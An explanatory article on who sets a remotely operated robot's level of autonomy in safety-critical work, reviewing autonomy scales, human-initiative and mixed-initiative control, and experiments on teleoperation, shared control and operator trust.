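# Who sets a robot's level of autonomy: operator authority in safety-critical work

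## Levels of robot autonomy and who can change them

Some remotely operated robots can do part of their work without a person steering them, and the operator can decide from minute to minute how large that part is. For example, the operator of a rescue robot inside a damaged building might sit outside at a laptop that shows a map, the robot's status and its camera feed. The operator can drive the robot directly with a joypad, or click a destination on the screen and let the robot find a route and drive there by itself. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, used a robot of this kind in experiments modelled on disaster response, and their operators could switch between the two modes during a run.

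Driving a robot by joypad is teleoperation, the direct remote control of its movements by a person. If the person clicks a destination instead, the robot drives itself there. The two methods differ in level of autonomy, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the robot does without a human command. ISO 8373, the international standard for robot vocabulary, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adopts this wording in its review of 86 studies of robots that use language models.

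When a robot has two levels of autonomy, the operator, the robot, or both within fixed limits must choose between them during the work. Disasters show why this choice is hard. After the 2011 tsunami, workers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant drove inspection robots for many hours in hazmat suits, after brief training and with radiation alarms going off. The robots had some autonomous functions, but Chiou and colleagues report that a lack of trust in those functions left the workers with only teleoperation. An operator this exhausted has much to gain from handing over the driving, but may also be a poor judge of when to do so.

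Rescue and nuclear work are safety-critical because a mistake can do severe, sometimes irreversible harm, and people have little time to correct it before the harm occurs. A rescue robot might, for example, bring loose masonry down on a survivor. *Designing by Degree*, a 2026 paper on uncrewed naval vessels, describes environments in which failures can have "immediate and severe consequences". The term "safety-critical" applies to the task rather than the machine, so the same rescue robot does nothing safety-critical in a practice maze. Evidence from mazes and simulators therefore comes from work that is not safety-critical, since a collision there hurts nobody.

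### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of autonomy levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at a time when nobody could build a fully autonomous robot for such jobs. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the ten levels as listed in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

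| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts by itself, then always informs the person |
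| 8 | Acts by itself and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts by itself and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts by itself and ignores the person |

The scale measures different things at different levels. Up to level 4, the levels differ in how much help the computer gives with a decision that the person still makes and carries out. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person agrees, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same amount of the work and only its reporting varies.

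The rescue robot is also hard to place on the scale. The operator clicks a destination, chosen without any help, which looks like level 1. The robot then picks the route and drives it without asking, which looks more like level 7.

Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and let each stage have its own level of autonomy. Suppose a rescue robot's sensors gather nearly all the information, so the level of the first stage is high. The analysis may be mixed, since software can mark a wall as an obstacle while the operator judges whether a shape under the rubble is a living person. The level of decision is low because the operator chooses the destination, and the level of action is high because the robot does the driving. If the operator takes over the driving with a joypad, the level of action drops, but the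 sensors go on gathering information as before. Saying only that "the robot is now at a low level of autonomy" would miss that the information stage is still highly autonomous.

Practitioners seem to find it natural for the level of autonomy to vary across the stages of a decision. *Designing by Degree* reports on three ways of dividing work between a crew and an uncrewed naval vessel. In the first, the crew delegates single tasks at every stage of the decision cycle. In the second, it delegates whole goals at every stage, and in the third, the level differs from stage to stage. The experts who evaluated them judged that the third best matched operations, regulation and the available technology. They were evaluating designs, so their judgement is evidence of what experts think is workable, not of how well a vessel would perform.

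The stages also make it easier to see the drawbacks of extra automation, which may save the operator work at one stage but leave them less able to do their job at another. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so designers should first look at its effect on the person. They were concerned with mental workload, loss of skill, and situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They were also concerned with complacency, which is checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants.

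### Who may change the level

A list of autonomy levels does not specify who moves the robot from one level to another. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs, treats the level as the amount of control or authority a system has for a given function. It lists as separate questions when the system gets that control and how people and machines divide authority. The human factors researcher Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, similarly treats the level as one design choice, alongside which function to automate and when. The National Academies use the term "flexible autonomy" when the level can change during the work, and they allow for two approaches to it, "adaptable" and "adaptive".

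In adaptable automation, which roboticists call human-initiative control, only the operator can change the level of autonomy during the task. For example, an operator who notices noise in the robot's sensor readings might expect the autonomous driving to get worse and take over with the joypad before anything goes wrong. In adaptive automation, which corresponds to robot-initiative control, only the machine can change the level, based on a rule or a measurement. Software could, for example, take over the driving whenever the joypad has been untouched for ten seconds, whether or not the operator wants it to.

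In mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the machine can change the level. The switching software of Chiou and colleagues compares the robot's progress with what an idealised planner would achieve and changes the level when the robot falls too far behind. The operator and the software can each cancel or replace what the other is doing, so they can end up in conflict over the controls, as happened in the team's experiment with a physical robot.

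Chiou and colleagues quote a definition by Jiang and Arkin under which initiative is mixed only when each party has the authority to step in and seize control. Software that recommends a change of level and then waits lacks that authority, so the system remains under human-initiative control. Other robots offer several levels but fix the choice at the start of the job. Their operators may have chosen the level beforehand, but nobody can change it once the robot is moving.

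Shared control is different again, because it involves no switch between levels. The commands of the operator and the robot are blended into one movement. Write U for the operator's command and P for the command that the robot computes from its prediction of what the operator wants. In the simplest version the robot carries out

(1 − a)U + aP,

where a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 this is teleoperation, at a = 1 the robot does all the driving, and in between the robot corrects the operator more or less strongly. Here the question of authority becomes a question about who sets a. Usually it is the software: in most such systems, according to Chiou and colleagues, the operator has no say in how the blending works.

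### Choosing, approving and stopping

An operator described as "in control" of a robot may have the power to choose its level of autonomy, to approve each action before it happens, or to stop the robot. An operator can have any one of these powers without the others.

Choosing a robot's level of autonomy is different from approving its actions or being able to stop it. A rescue operator who clicks a destination chooses a level, but does not approve each turn the robot then makes. If a robot requires approval before every movement and this setting cannot be changed, the operator approves every movement without having chosen the level. A robot that changes its own level may still have an emergency stop button, but the button only lets people nearby stop the robot.

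Stopping also differs from takeover, in which the operator resumes control from a robot that was acting by itself. An experimental system for mechanical arms, under development at MIT in the late 1970s, had a separate control for each. Pulling on the control stick restored manual control at once, while pressing the stop button halted all action until the operator signalled what to do next. Stopping is useful only when the robot can safely stay still, as a ground robot on a firm floor usually can. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it.

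The powers to approve a robot's actions, to stop it and to choose its level of autonomy make different demands on the operator. Approval takes a little of the operator's time for every action, so it becomes a burden when actions come quickly. Stopping the robot takes almost no time, but the operator has to be watching and recognise trouble before it is too late. To choose the level, the operator has to predict how well the robot would handle the next stretch of work and how well they would handle it themselves. Evidence that people are good at one of these tasks is weak evidence that they are good at another.

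The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" came into wide use in the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person has started or approved the action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but a person can abort the action. On the ten-level scale, the person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person is out of the loop unless the robot has a separate means of interruption. *Designing by Degree* similarly labels each level of an eight-level NASA scale as in, on or out of the loop.

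The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify who chooses the robot's level of autonomy. A supervisor can be on the loop of a machine whose level somebody else fixed months ago. A person who is in the loop may be on it minutes later because the software switched levels. For the same reason, a rule that demands "human control" is unclear unless it specifies which power the human must have.

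### Are levels the right description?

Many researchers think that scales of autonomy levels have done harm. Their main complaint is that these scales suggest a trade-off, in which more autonomy for the machine means less for the person, and hide how much the two depend on each other.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines use cockpit automation. Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, but dropped the rigid levels after they concluded from experience that the hierarchy did not exist. A pilot can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other functions independently, and nobody can say which of two combinations is "higher".

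The four stages partly address this, since they replace a single level with four, but they do less about the complaint about dependence. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises a journal debate from the year before in which several contributors made this complaint. Naikar objected that levels describe who does what at a given moment but leave out who *could* do what, which a team needs to know when something breaks. Lee argued that designers should not treat automation as a single independent element when its behaviour depends on the other agents around it. In the damaged building, levels would not show that the robot's route is only as good as the destination the operator picks, or that the operator picks destinations on a map that may come from the robot.

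Jamieson and Skraaning also object that levels predict very little in complex work. An earlier review by Onnasch and others pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, and listed the rank correlations between degree of automation and outcome. Such a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relation. Twelve of the fifteen values are zero. The two nonzero values for routine performance have opposite signs, with −0.816 for military personnel who routed uncrewed aircraft and 1 for airline pilots.

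This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a design from a scale of autonomy levels, but it doesn't prove that levels make no difference. The ranking method counts a difference between conditions only if it was statistically significant, so an experiment can produce a zero simply because it was too small to detect a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method, and they accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple work.

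Defenders of levels of autonomy claim less for them than critics suppose, or at least less than they once did. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, report that Sheridan explained in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and that the US road-safety regulator's categories for cars are a key example of levels that do not suit their context. Kaber recommends a scale of levels for the first, conceptual phase of design, when engineers need to list the feasible divisions of work and project their likely effects. For detailed design he suggests a more descriptive version, with fuller projections of each level's effects. Across the later phases he recommends other methods alongside the levels, including ones that analyse how the parties depend on each other. *Designing by Degree* presents levels as a shared language for designers, engineers,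 commanders and policy-makers, who otherwise have trouble telling whether they are discussing the same machine.

That modest use seems defensible. Researchers can report that an operator switched from the joypad to the click, or compare operators who could switch with those who could not, as long as they name the two settings and explain clearly what the robot does in each. They don't need to rank the settings on a single scale or have a theory that predicts performance from that ranking.

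The critics' example is still relevant to who should be in charge, because the airlines left more decisions to the pilot when they gave up their rigid levels. Their revised policies let the pilot use whatever combination of functions suited the situation.

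## What operators contribute when they set the level

The airlines' revised policies assume that a pilot in the cockpit is better able to judge which functions suit the situation than someone writing a rule in advance. Four separate arguments support trusting an operator's judgement in this way. They depend on different facts, so one can fail in a given job while the others hold.

### Four arguments for operator authority

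Operators know what a task is for, and they often know things that the robot's sensors miss. A rescue operator may have heard over the radio that fine wires, too thin for the robot's laser sensor to detect, hang across a corridor. Such knowledge supports operator authority over the level only if it helps the operator choose the level. Knowing about the wires does, because it gives the operator a reason to take the joystick. Knowing which room a family was sleeping in helps the operator pick a destination, which they could do even if the robot always did the driving. The operator also has to perceive the scene well enough from a distance, but Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, point out that a robot-mounted camera gives a restricted view and poor depth perception.

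Operators can also change the level before performance drops. Software that tracks the robot's progress can react only once progress slows, while an operator who sees smoke ahead can take over before the robot reaches it. This works only if there are visible signs of trouble and the operator has enough spare attention to notice them. Chiou and colleagues assume that people who understand the system and the situation can tell when they need to step in. They are less confident that operators will hand the driving to the robot, because an operator who is absorbed in a distraction may never do so.

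Deciding who should drive may also help the operator stay engaged, since it gives them a reason to keep watching the robot. That requires them to revisit the decision throughout the task. An operator who picks a level at the start and then forgets about it is no more engaged than one whose level the designer fixed. The decisions also can't take more attention than they bring to the task.

Finally, an operator should find it easier to predict a machine whose level they set themselves, because the level won't change without their knowledge. They still have to know what the robot does at that level, but Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save people any mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. He proposes that the operator's instructions should shape what the machine reports back. An operator who has told a robot to search the east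 rooms and stay off the stairs needs to know about a blocked door but not about each turn.

A small survey suggests that people feel more in control of an autonomous machine if they set it up themselves. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate, among other things, how much control they would have and how predictable the outcomes would be. On a five-point scale, a robot that acted autonomously after the user had programmed it scored about 0.9 points lower than one the user steered throughout. An autonomous robot running the manufacturer's program scored about 1.9 points lower than the steered robot. However, the participants never operated any of these robots, and a person can feel in control of a machine and still predict its behavior wrongly.

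Giving operators a choice doesn't always improve results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information they saw about an automated system's workings. The operators used the automation no more accurately than they did with a fixed setting.

### The Birmingham experiment

Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham designed their 2016 experiment so that the robot and the operator would each struggle for part of the time. Participants drove a simulated robot along the only path through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back. They saw the maze through the robot's camera and on a complete map with the robot's estimated position.

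In one part of the maze, the researchers added random noise to the robot's laser readings, which made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, they gave the participant a series of ten cards. Each card showed two three-dimensional objects, and the participant had to say whether they were the same object, rotated, or mirror images. The noise and the cards each occurred once on the way out and once on the way back, never at the same time.

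Every participant did the run in three control modes, in an order that varied from person to person. In teleoperation, they used only the joystick. In the autonomy mode, they clicked destinations on the map and could use the joystick only if the experimenter told them to free a stuck robot. Under human-initiative control, they could switch between the joystick and the map at any time by pressing a button.

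The researchers told participants to give the cards priority over the driving. In a pilot study they had asked people to do both as well as they could, and some had ignored the cards or guessed the answers. The researchers also offered a gift voucher for the best combined performance. Before the measured runs, everyone had to complete a training course in all three modes, within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with the noise and the cards. Of the 24 participants, 23 produced usable data. The table gives their average results, including scores on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that measures how demanding a person found a task.

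| Measure (lower is better) | Human-initiative control | Teleoperation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 413.6 | 429.6 | 483.9 |
| Collisions | 0.57 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Score: time plus 10 seconds per collision | 419.2 | 453.9 | 490.0 |
| Time for one series of cards, in seconds | 39.3 | 41.7 | 39.5 |
| Errors in one series of cards | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| NASA-TLX | 41.4 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

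Human-initiative control was faster than teleoperation (p < 0.05, meaning a gap this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the modes were equal) and autonomy (p < 0.01). It led to fewer collisions than teleoperation (p < 0.01) and about as many as autonomy. Its combined score was better than that of either other mode (p < 0.01), and teleoperation's was better than autonomy's (p < 0.05). Performance on the cards did not differ significantly between the modes, so the operators didn't drive better by neglecting the cards.

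Human-initiative control was only 16 seconds, or about 4%, faster than teleoperation, but it reduced collisions by a larger margin. The researchers played back the teleoperation runs and found that most collisions happened during the card task, among participants who tried to drive and answer at once. Under human-initiative control, these participants could let the robot drive while they answered, and take the joystick back when noise disturbed the robot.

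Chiou and colleagues conclude that operators use the switch efficiently with enough training. That seems right for this maze, but the maze made the choice fairly easy. Either the robot or the operator was always unimpaired, and the participants had practised with both disturbances. In a damaged building, the sensors may fail just as the operator has to answer the radio. The experiment also compared operators who could switch with operators who could not, so it shows that the switch helps trained operators but leaves open whether software would have chosen better moments to use it.

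Some operators seem to have acted early. Chiou's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, covers the same experiment and also reports an advantage over teleoperation with a real robot. It describes one participant who switched 37 times, briefly taking the joystick wherever he felt that the robot was driving poorly, for example around sharp corners. This does not show that his interventions helped.

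Participants rated human-initiative control as more demanding than autonomy but less demanding than teleoperation (p < 0.05 for both). Most were visibly more relaxed in the autonomy mode. They called human-initiative control "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", because they felt more involved, and many strongly preferred it. The researchers didn't measure situation awareness, so it's unclear whether the participants who felt more involved also noticed more.

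### Calling a play

The Birmingham operators had only two settings, but an operator will often want something in between, such as a robot that drives itself but stays out of one room. Delegation interfaces allow this by letting the operator pick a named plan and decide how much of it to leave to the machine. The best-known example is Playbook, which *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) proposed for groups of uncrewed vehicles. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play the whole team knows and the players work out the details on the field.

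Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that this kind of delegation needs a task model that the operator and the machine share. The model is a hierarchy, which for a rescue robot might have "search the ground floor" at the top, then parts such as entering the building, sweeping each room and reporting what is there, and single movements at the bottom. The operator can assign the whole search and leave the details to the robot, go one level down and set the order of the rooms, or go to the bottom and steer the robot through a doorway by hand.

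On this view, a level of automation is a pattern of roles and permissions attached to particular tasks. This avoids the problem the airlines had, because nobody has to decide whether a search with a fixed order of rooms is "higher" than one that avoids the stairs. Miller and Parasuraman expect this flexibility to improve situation awareness and performance and make the workload more balanced. They also describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

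In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call automated plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

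In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they found the work slightly more demanding. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

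The result with an unpredictable opponent fits the argument from the operator's knowledge, since a plan made in advance goes out of date when the other side changes its behaviour. The result with eight robots shows that this benefit can disappear. The likely reason is that an operator with twice as many robots has half as much time for each, which leaves no time for the extra work of making choices in a flexible interface.

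The psychologist Gloria Calhoun argued for adaptable automation in a 2022 *Human Factors* article, *Adaptable (not adaptive) automation: Forefront of human–automation teaming*. Smith, Mott and Williams cite the article in *Robot, Take the Joystick* for the idea that a person can assign a system's level of autonomy as the situation changes. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether this is better than adaptive automation, in which the machine chooses the level. The Birmingham and RoboFlag experiments show that people do better with more options than with fewer, but showing that the operator should choose *instead of* the machine would require an experiment that includes a machine that chooses.

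### When operators leave the autonomy unused

Operator authority is worth little if operators never use the robot's autonomous functions. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin blame distrust for the reliance on teleoperation at Fukushima, where tired workers had to steer robots through every easy stretch that the robots could have driven by themselves. Thick concrete makes teleoperation harder because it weakens the wireless link, and a cable used instead can get tangled.

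Chiou's 2016 paper with Bieksaite gives a different reason why robots at such sites remain under direct control, which is that autonomous methods are not robust enough to be completely self-sufficient in unstructured and uncertain places. If so, some of the distrust was sound judgement. But a robot doesn't need to be completely self-sufficient if its operator can switch between autonomy and direct control. A robot that can't be left alone in a reactor building may still manage a clear corridor while the operator rests or talks to a colleague. How much the distrust hampered work at Fukushima depends on how many clear stretches like this there were.

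Training probably explains part of the difference between Fukushima and the Birmingham maze. The Birmingham participants had to complete a course in every mode before starting, with the robot's sensors deliberately made to fail, so they had seen what the autonomy could and could not do. The Fukushima workers had only brief training. An operator with so little training has little basis for trusting the autonomy, but knows what the joystick will do.

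Professionals in space robotics are divided about how far to trust operators. Smith and colleagues interviewed five of them, each from a different company. Most were engineers who had moved into management, and one had worked as a spacecraft operator. One interviewee thought people would always have a role because they sometimes "understand a situation ... comprehensively better than a computer", but did not want operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another did not trust operators' decisions until they had developed a feel for how things move in space.

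Some of the control that these companies give people has little to do with performance. One company lets people abort an operation so that they will trust the system, although its representative said that an abort at the wrong moment could increase the risk. On another mission, the designers gave astronauts tasks so that they would feel involved, and admitted that they "didn't really need humans there". Distance rules out other kinds of control. One interviewee described a mission where the delay is an hour or more and operations last only a few minutes, so the work is over before an operator on Earth sees it begin.

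Five interviews, mostly with managers, produced a useful test for the argument from knowledge, though they can't establish how good operators are. When one interviewee's team designs a system, it asks whether the person or the machine will have more information in a given situation, and whether an intervention would leave the machine unable to carry on by itself. If the machine has more information, or can't recover from being interrupted, the operator's authority may do harm.

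### Rescuing a learned policy

The Birmingham robot planned its routes on a map. Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a program that is trained on large amounts of data and turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The policy can work well in familiar scenes but fail when somebody moves the object it should pick up. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person with a gamepad could rescue a robot arm when this happens.

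Their method is a form of shared control, in which a is the policy's share of the blended command. If the person does nothing, a is 1 and the policy has full control of the arm's movement. Once the person moves the controls, one of three rules sets a. In the takeover rule a drops to 0, so the person's command replaces the policy's. In equal blending a is 0.5. The agreement rule uses the angle θ between the two commands:

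a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

If both commands point the same way, a is close to 1 and the policy's command dominates. If they are at right angles, a is 0.5. If they point in opposite directions, a is close to 0 and the person's command dominates.

Fourteen people without disabilities tried the method in simulation, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They had three minutes to get used to each setting and did not know which rule was active.

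| | Policy alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success with the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| NASA-TLX in simulation | – | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| NASA-TLX with the real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

With the real arm, all three rules led to significantly more successes than teleoperation, and people had to steer less than half the time. In simulation, only the agreement rule had a significant advantage. Equal blending did no better than teleoperation there, probably because one task required a long movement against the policy. If the person pushes left and the policy pushes right with equal strength, the commands cancel out and the arm stays still.

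The takeover rule comes closest to human-initiative control, since the operator alone decides from moment to moment who moves the arm. With the other two rules, the operator decides when to step in, but the researchers' formula sets how much weight the intervention gets. Of the three, takeover had the highest success rate with the real arm, and equal blending had the lowest in simulation. These results mildly support operator authority.

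Coarse corrections were enough, because the person only had to bring the arm back to a state from which the policy could finish the task. In a further test with expert users, the researchers moved the target object from its usual position. When they moved it 15 centimetres or more, the policy alone succeeded in 22.9% of attempts. With a person's help, it succeeded in 94.4% under equal blending and 93.3% under the agreement rule.

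This is good evidence that a person can notice what a machine misses, but the tasks involved cups and pens, and a failed attempt hurt nobody. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their method can fail when the policy is confidently wrong, and that the two blending rules may steer a held object into an obstacle if the policy goes left around it while the person goes right.

A man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots also tried the system but preferred teleoperation overall. With the real arm, he succeeded just as often under teleoperation as with assistance, though the assisted runs were faster. He rated teleoperation as the least demanding (27.5 on the NASA-TLX, against 36.7 to 44.2 for the three rules). The researchers suspect that his expertise explains his preference and ratings, and they had not trained him with the blended modes.

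### Does the pair beat either party alone?

In the Birmingham maze and with the learned policy, a person and a machine together did better than either did alone. But in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and found that the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

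Results varied widely around the average. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place, combinations of people and AI often fell short in tasks that involved making decisions and showed more promise in creative ones. They were also more likely to succeed when people were better at the task than the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), a commentary on the study, cites detecting fake reviews as a task where the AI was better. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

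In both robot experiments, people did better than the machine. Teleoperation scored better than autonomy in the Birmingham maze, and with the real arm, people succeeded about four times as often as the policy. The gains in these experiments therefore fit the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but they are weak evidence about what happens when the machine is better.

Zhou and colleagues report a case in which an operator improved the results of a policy that performed better than the operator did alone. On simulated kitchen tasks, the policy alone completed 91.3% of the steps it attempted. An expert user with a joystick completed 47.4% under the standard time limit and 86.8% with three times as long. Together they completed 94.9%, with human input for about 14% of the time. They finished all five steps of a task in 23 of 30 attempts, against 19 for the policy alone. Because the difference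 is only four attempts and the user was an expert, the result is little evidence of how often a weaker operator can improve a stronger policy.

Judging whether a review is fake resembles only some of a robot operator's work, such as deciding whether to accept the software's classification of a shape under the rubble as a person, or whether to approve a movement the robot suggests. In each case, a person accepts or rejects the AI's answer. The poor results for such decisions are a reason to be cautious about giving operators the final say over a machine that is more accurate than they are.

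Driving a robot is different because it goes on for minutes and the operator sees the effects of a choice in time to change it. Creative tasks such as writing also allow correction along the way, but a bad draft does no damage before somebody revises it, whereas a robot may hit a wall before its operator corrects the choice. The better results for creative work are therefore a poor guide to rescue or nuclear work.

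To choose the level, operators must judge whether they or the robot would do better on the next stretch, and they may judge wrongly. As robots improve, the robot will more often be the better choice, and an operator who keeps taking over out of habit will make the results worse. However, Vaccaro and colleagues compare the pair with whichever party does better over the whole task. In the Birmingham maze, the better driver changed several times within a single run. Teleoperation was the better of the two fixed modes overall, but operators who could switch beat it by almost 35 seconds on the combined score.

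## How operators decide when to switch, and when they choose badly

An operator about to hand the driving to a robot rarely has figures for how well either of them would manage the next stretch. Operators go by how much they trust the robot and how confident they are in their own driving, and either impression can be wrong.

### Trust minus self-confidence

People often leave automation off when their confidence in doing a task by hand exceeds their trust in the machine. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) credits this finding to Lee and Moray (1994). Trust here is the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

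Lee and Moray worked with a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could control the process by hand or leave it to three automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his doctoral thesis under Moray, tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence while the plant developed faults, and modelled how much they used the controllers over time. In simplified form, the model is

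U(now) = r·U(before) + s·(T − C) + b.

U is how much the operator uses the automation, T is their trust in it, C is their confidence in their own manual control, and b is their personal bias for or against automation. s sets how strongly the gap between trust and confidence affects behaviour, and r, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old habit carries over. Lee's full model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. It also described operators' behaviour in a further experiment with different faults, where their biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

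The model uses the difference between trust in the automation (T) and the operator's self-confidence (C), so distrust alone doesn't explain why an operator leaves automation off. An operator who thinks a robot drives badly will still let it drive if they think they would do worse. Another may switch to the joystick because a good practice session has made them more confident, even though their opinion of the robot hasn't changed.

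The carry-over term r produces inertia. Suppose r is 0.5 and an operator uses autonomy 80% of the time. A sensor fault then lowers their trust so far that they would eventually settle at 20%. On the next run they still use autonomy 50% of the time, then 35%, then 27.5%. Lee found that trust itself also lags, with the effects of a fault spread over several trials. An operator may therefore keep using a faulty function for a while, and later keep avoiding it after the fault is fixed.

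Operators may be slower to return to autonomy than to leave it. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, cite an experiment by Desai and others that found this delay after the robot's reliability recovered. Operators in the experiment could switch between full autonomy and robot-assisted driving. A likely reason for the delay is that people who drive by hand get no new evidence of how well the robot would have driven.

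Trust and self-confidence are good guides only if they match what the robot and the operator can do. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, predict that people's use of an aid depends on the difference in reliability between the aid and manual operation. Operators have to estimate both, and they don't do it by calculation alone. According to Lee's *Trust in automation*, people also form trust by analogy and feeling.

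### Overuse and underuse

Operators can overuse automation by relying on it too much, or underuse it by neglecting it when it would help. Parasuraman and Riley call these "misuse" and "disuse". A rescue operator can do both within a few minutes, letting the robot drive on into smoke that blinds its sensors and then steering it by hand through a clear corridor while trying to answer the radio.

Underuse can cause accidents as well as overuse, as in the collisions of Birmingham participants who steered by hand during the card task. Whether overuse or underuse is worse depends on what the robot and the operator each do badly.

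An observer can't easily tell whether an operator is making either mistake. Someone who drives by hand 90% of the time may be working where the robot fails 90% of the time. A reliable function that an operator rightly trusts may still not be worth turning on. Parasuraman and Riley add that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict.

### When leaving an aid off makes sense

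Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, analysed the behaviour of five people who each flew a simulated scout helicopter alone. In 30-minute missions, they looked for cargo and engaged enemy craft over partly forested country. They also directed four other helicopters by typing commands, which took their attention away from flying. An autopilot could fly the scout to any point they marked on a map, avoiding trees on the way, but its top speed was 75% of the manual top speed and it used more fuel.

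The experimenters expected people to turn on the autopilot before typing and take back manual control afterwards, but nobody did. Two people used the autopilot almost all the time and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

The autopilot probably took too long to turn on. Marking a point and pressing the button took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some typed commands were urgent, and delaying them made the pilot more likely to lose one of the other helicopters for the rest of the mission. If the pilot ignored the scout, it just coasted to a stop in mid-air.

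Kirlik used a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the best choice depends only on the current state, to work out when the expected strategy would be worthwhile. The model has four states, because the scout is under either manual or autopilot control and the pilot either has or doesn't have a command to type. The autopilot earns one point per second. Manual flight earns M points per second, but nothing while the pilot is typing. Each second spent turning on the autopilot earns nothing, and also incurs a penalty P if a command is waiting.

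Suppose the pilot has 40 seconds between typing sessions, each session lasts 10 seconds, M is 1.4 and P is zero. A pilot who always flies by hand earns 40 × 1.4 = 56 points per 50-second cycle, or 1.12 points per second. A pilot who uses the autopilot while typing earns another 10 points, but switching makes each cycle longer. If turning the autopilot on and off takes one second each, the pilot earns 66 points in 52 seconds, or about 1.27 per second. If turning it on takes 8 seconds instead, roughly what the laboratory's autopilot needed, the pilot earns the same 66 points in 59 seconds. That is again about 1.12 per second, so the pilot gains nothing by switching.

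A penalty for delay makes switching even less attractive. With P at 5, switching for each typing session is worthwhile only if the autopilot takes a second or less to turn on. Otherwise the best policy is to stay in one mode throughout, which is close to what three of the five people did.

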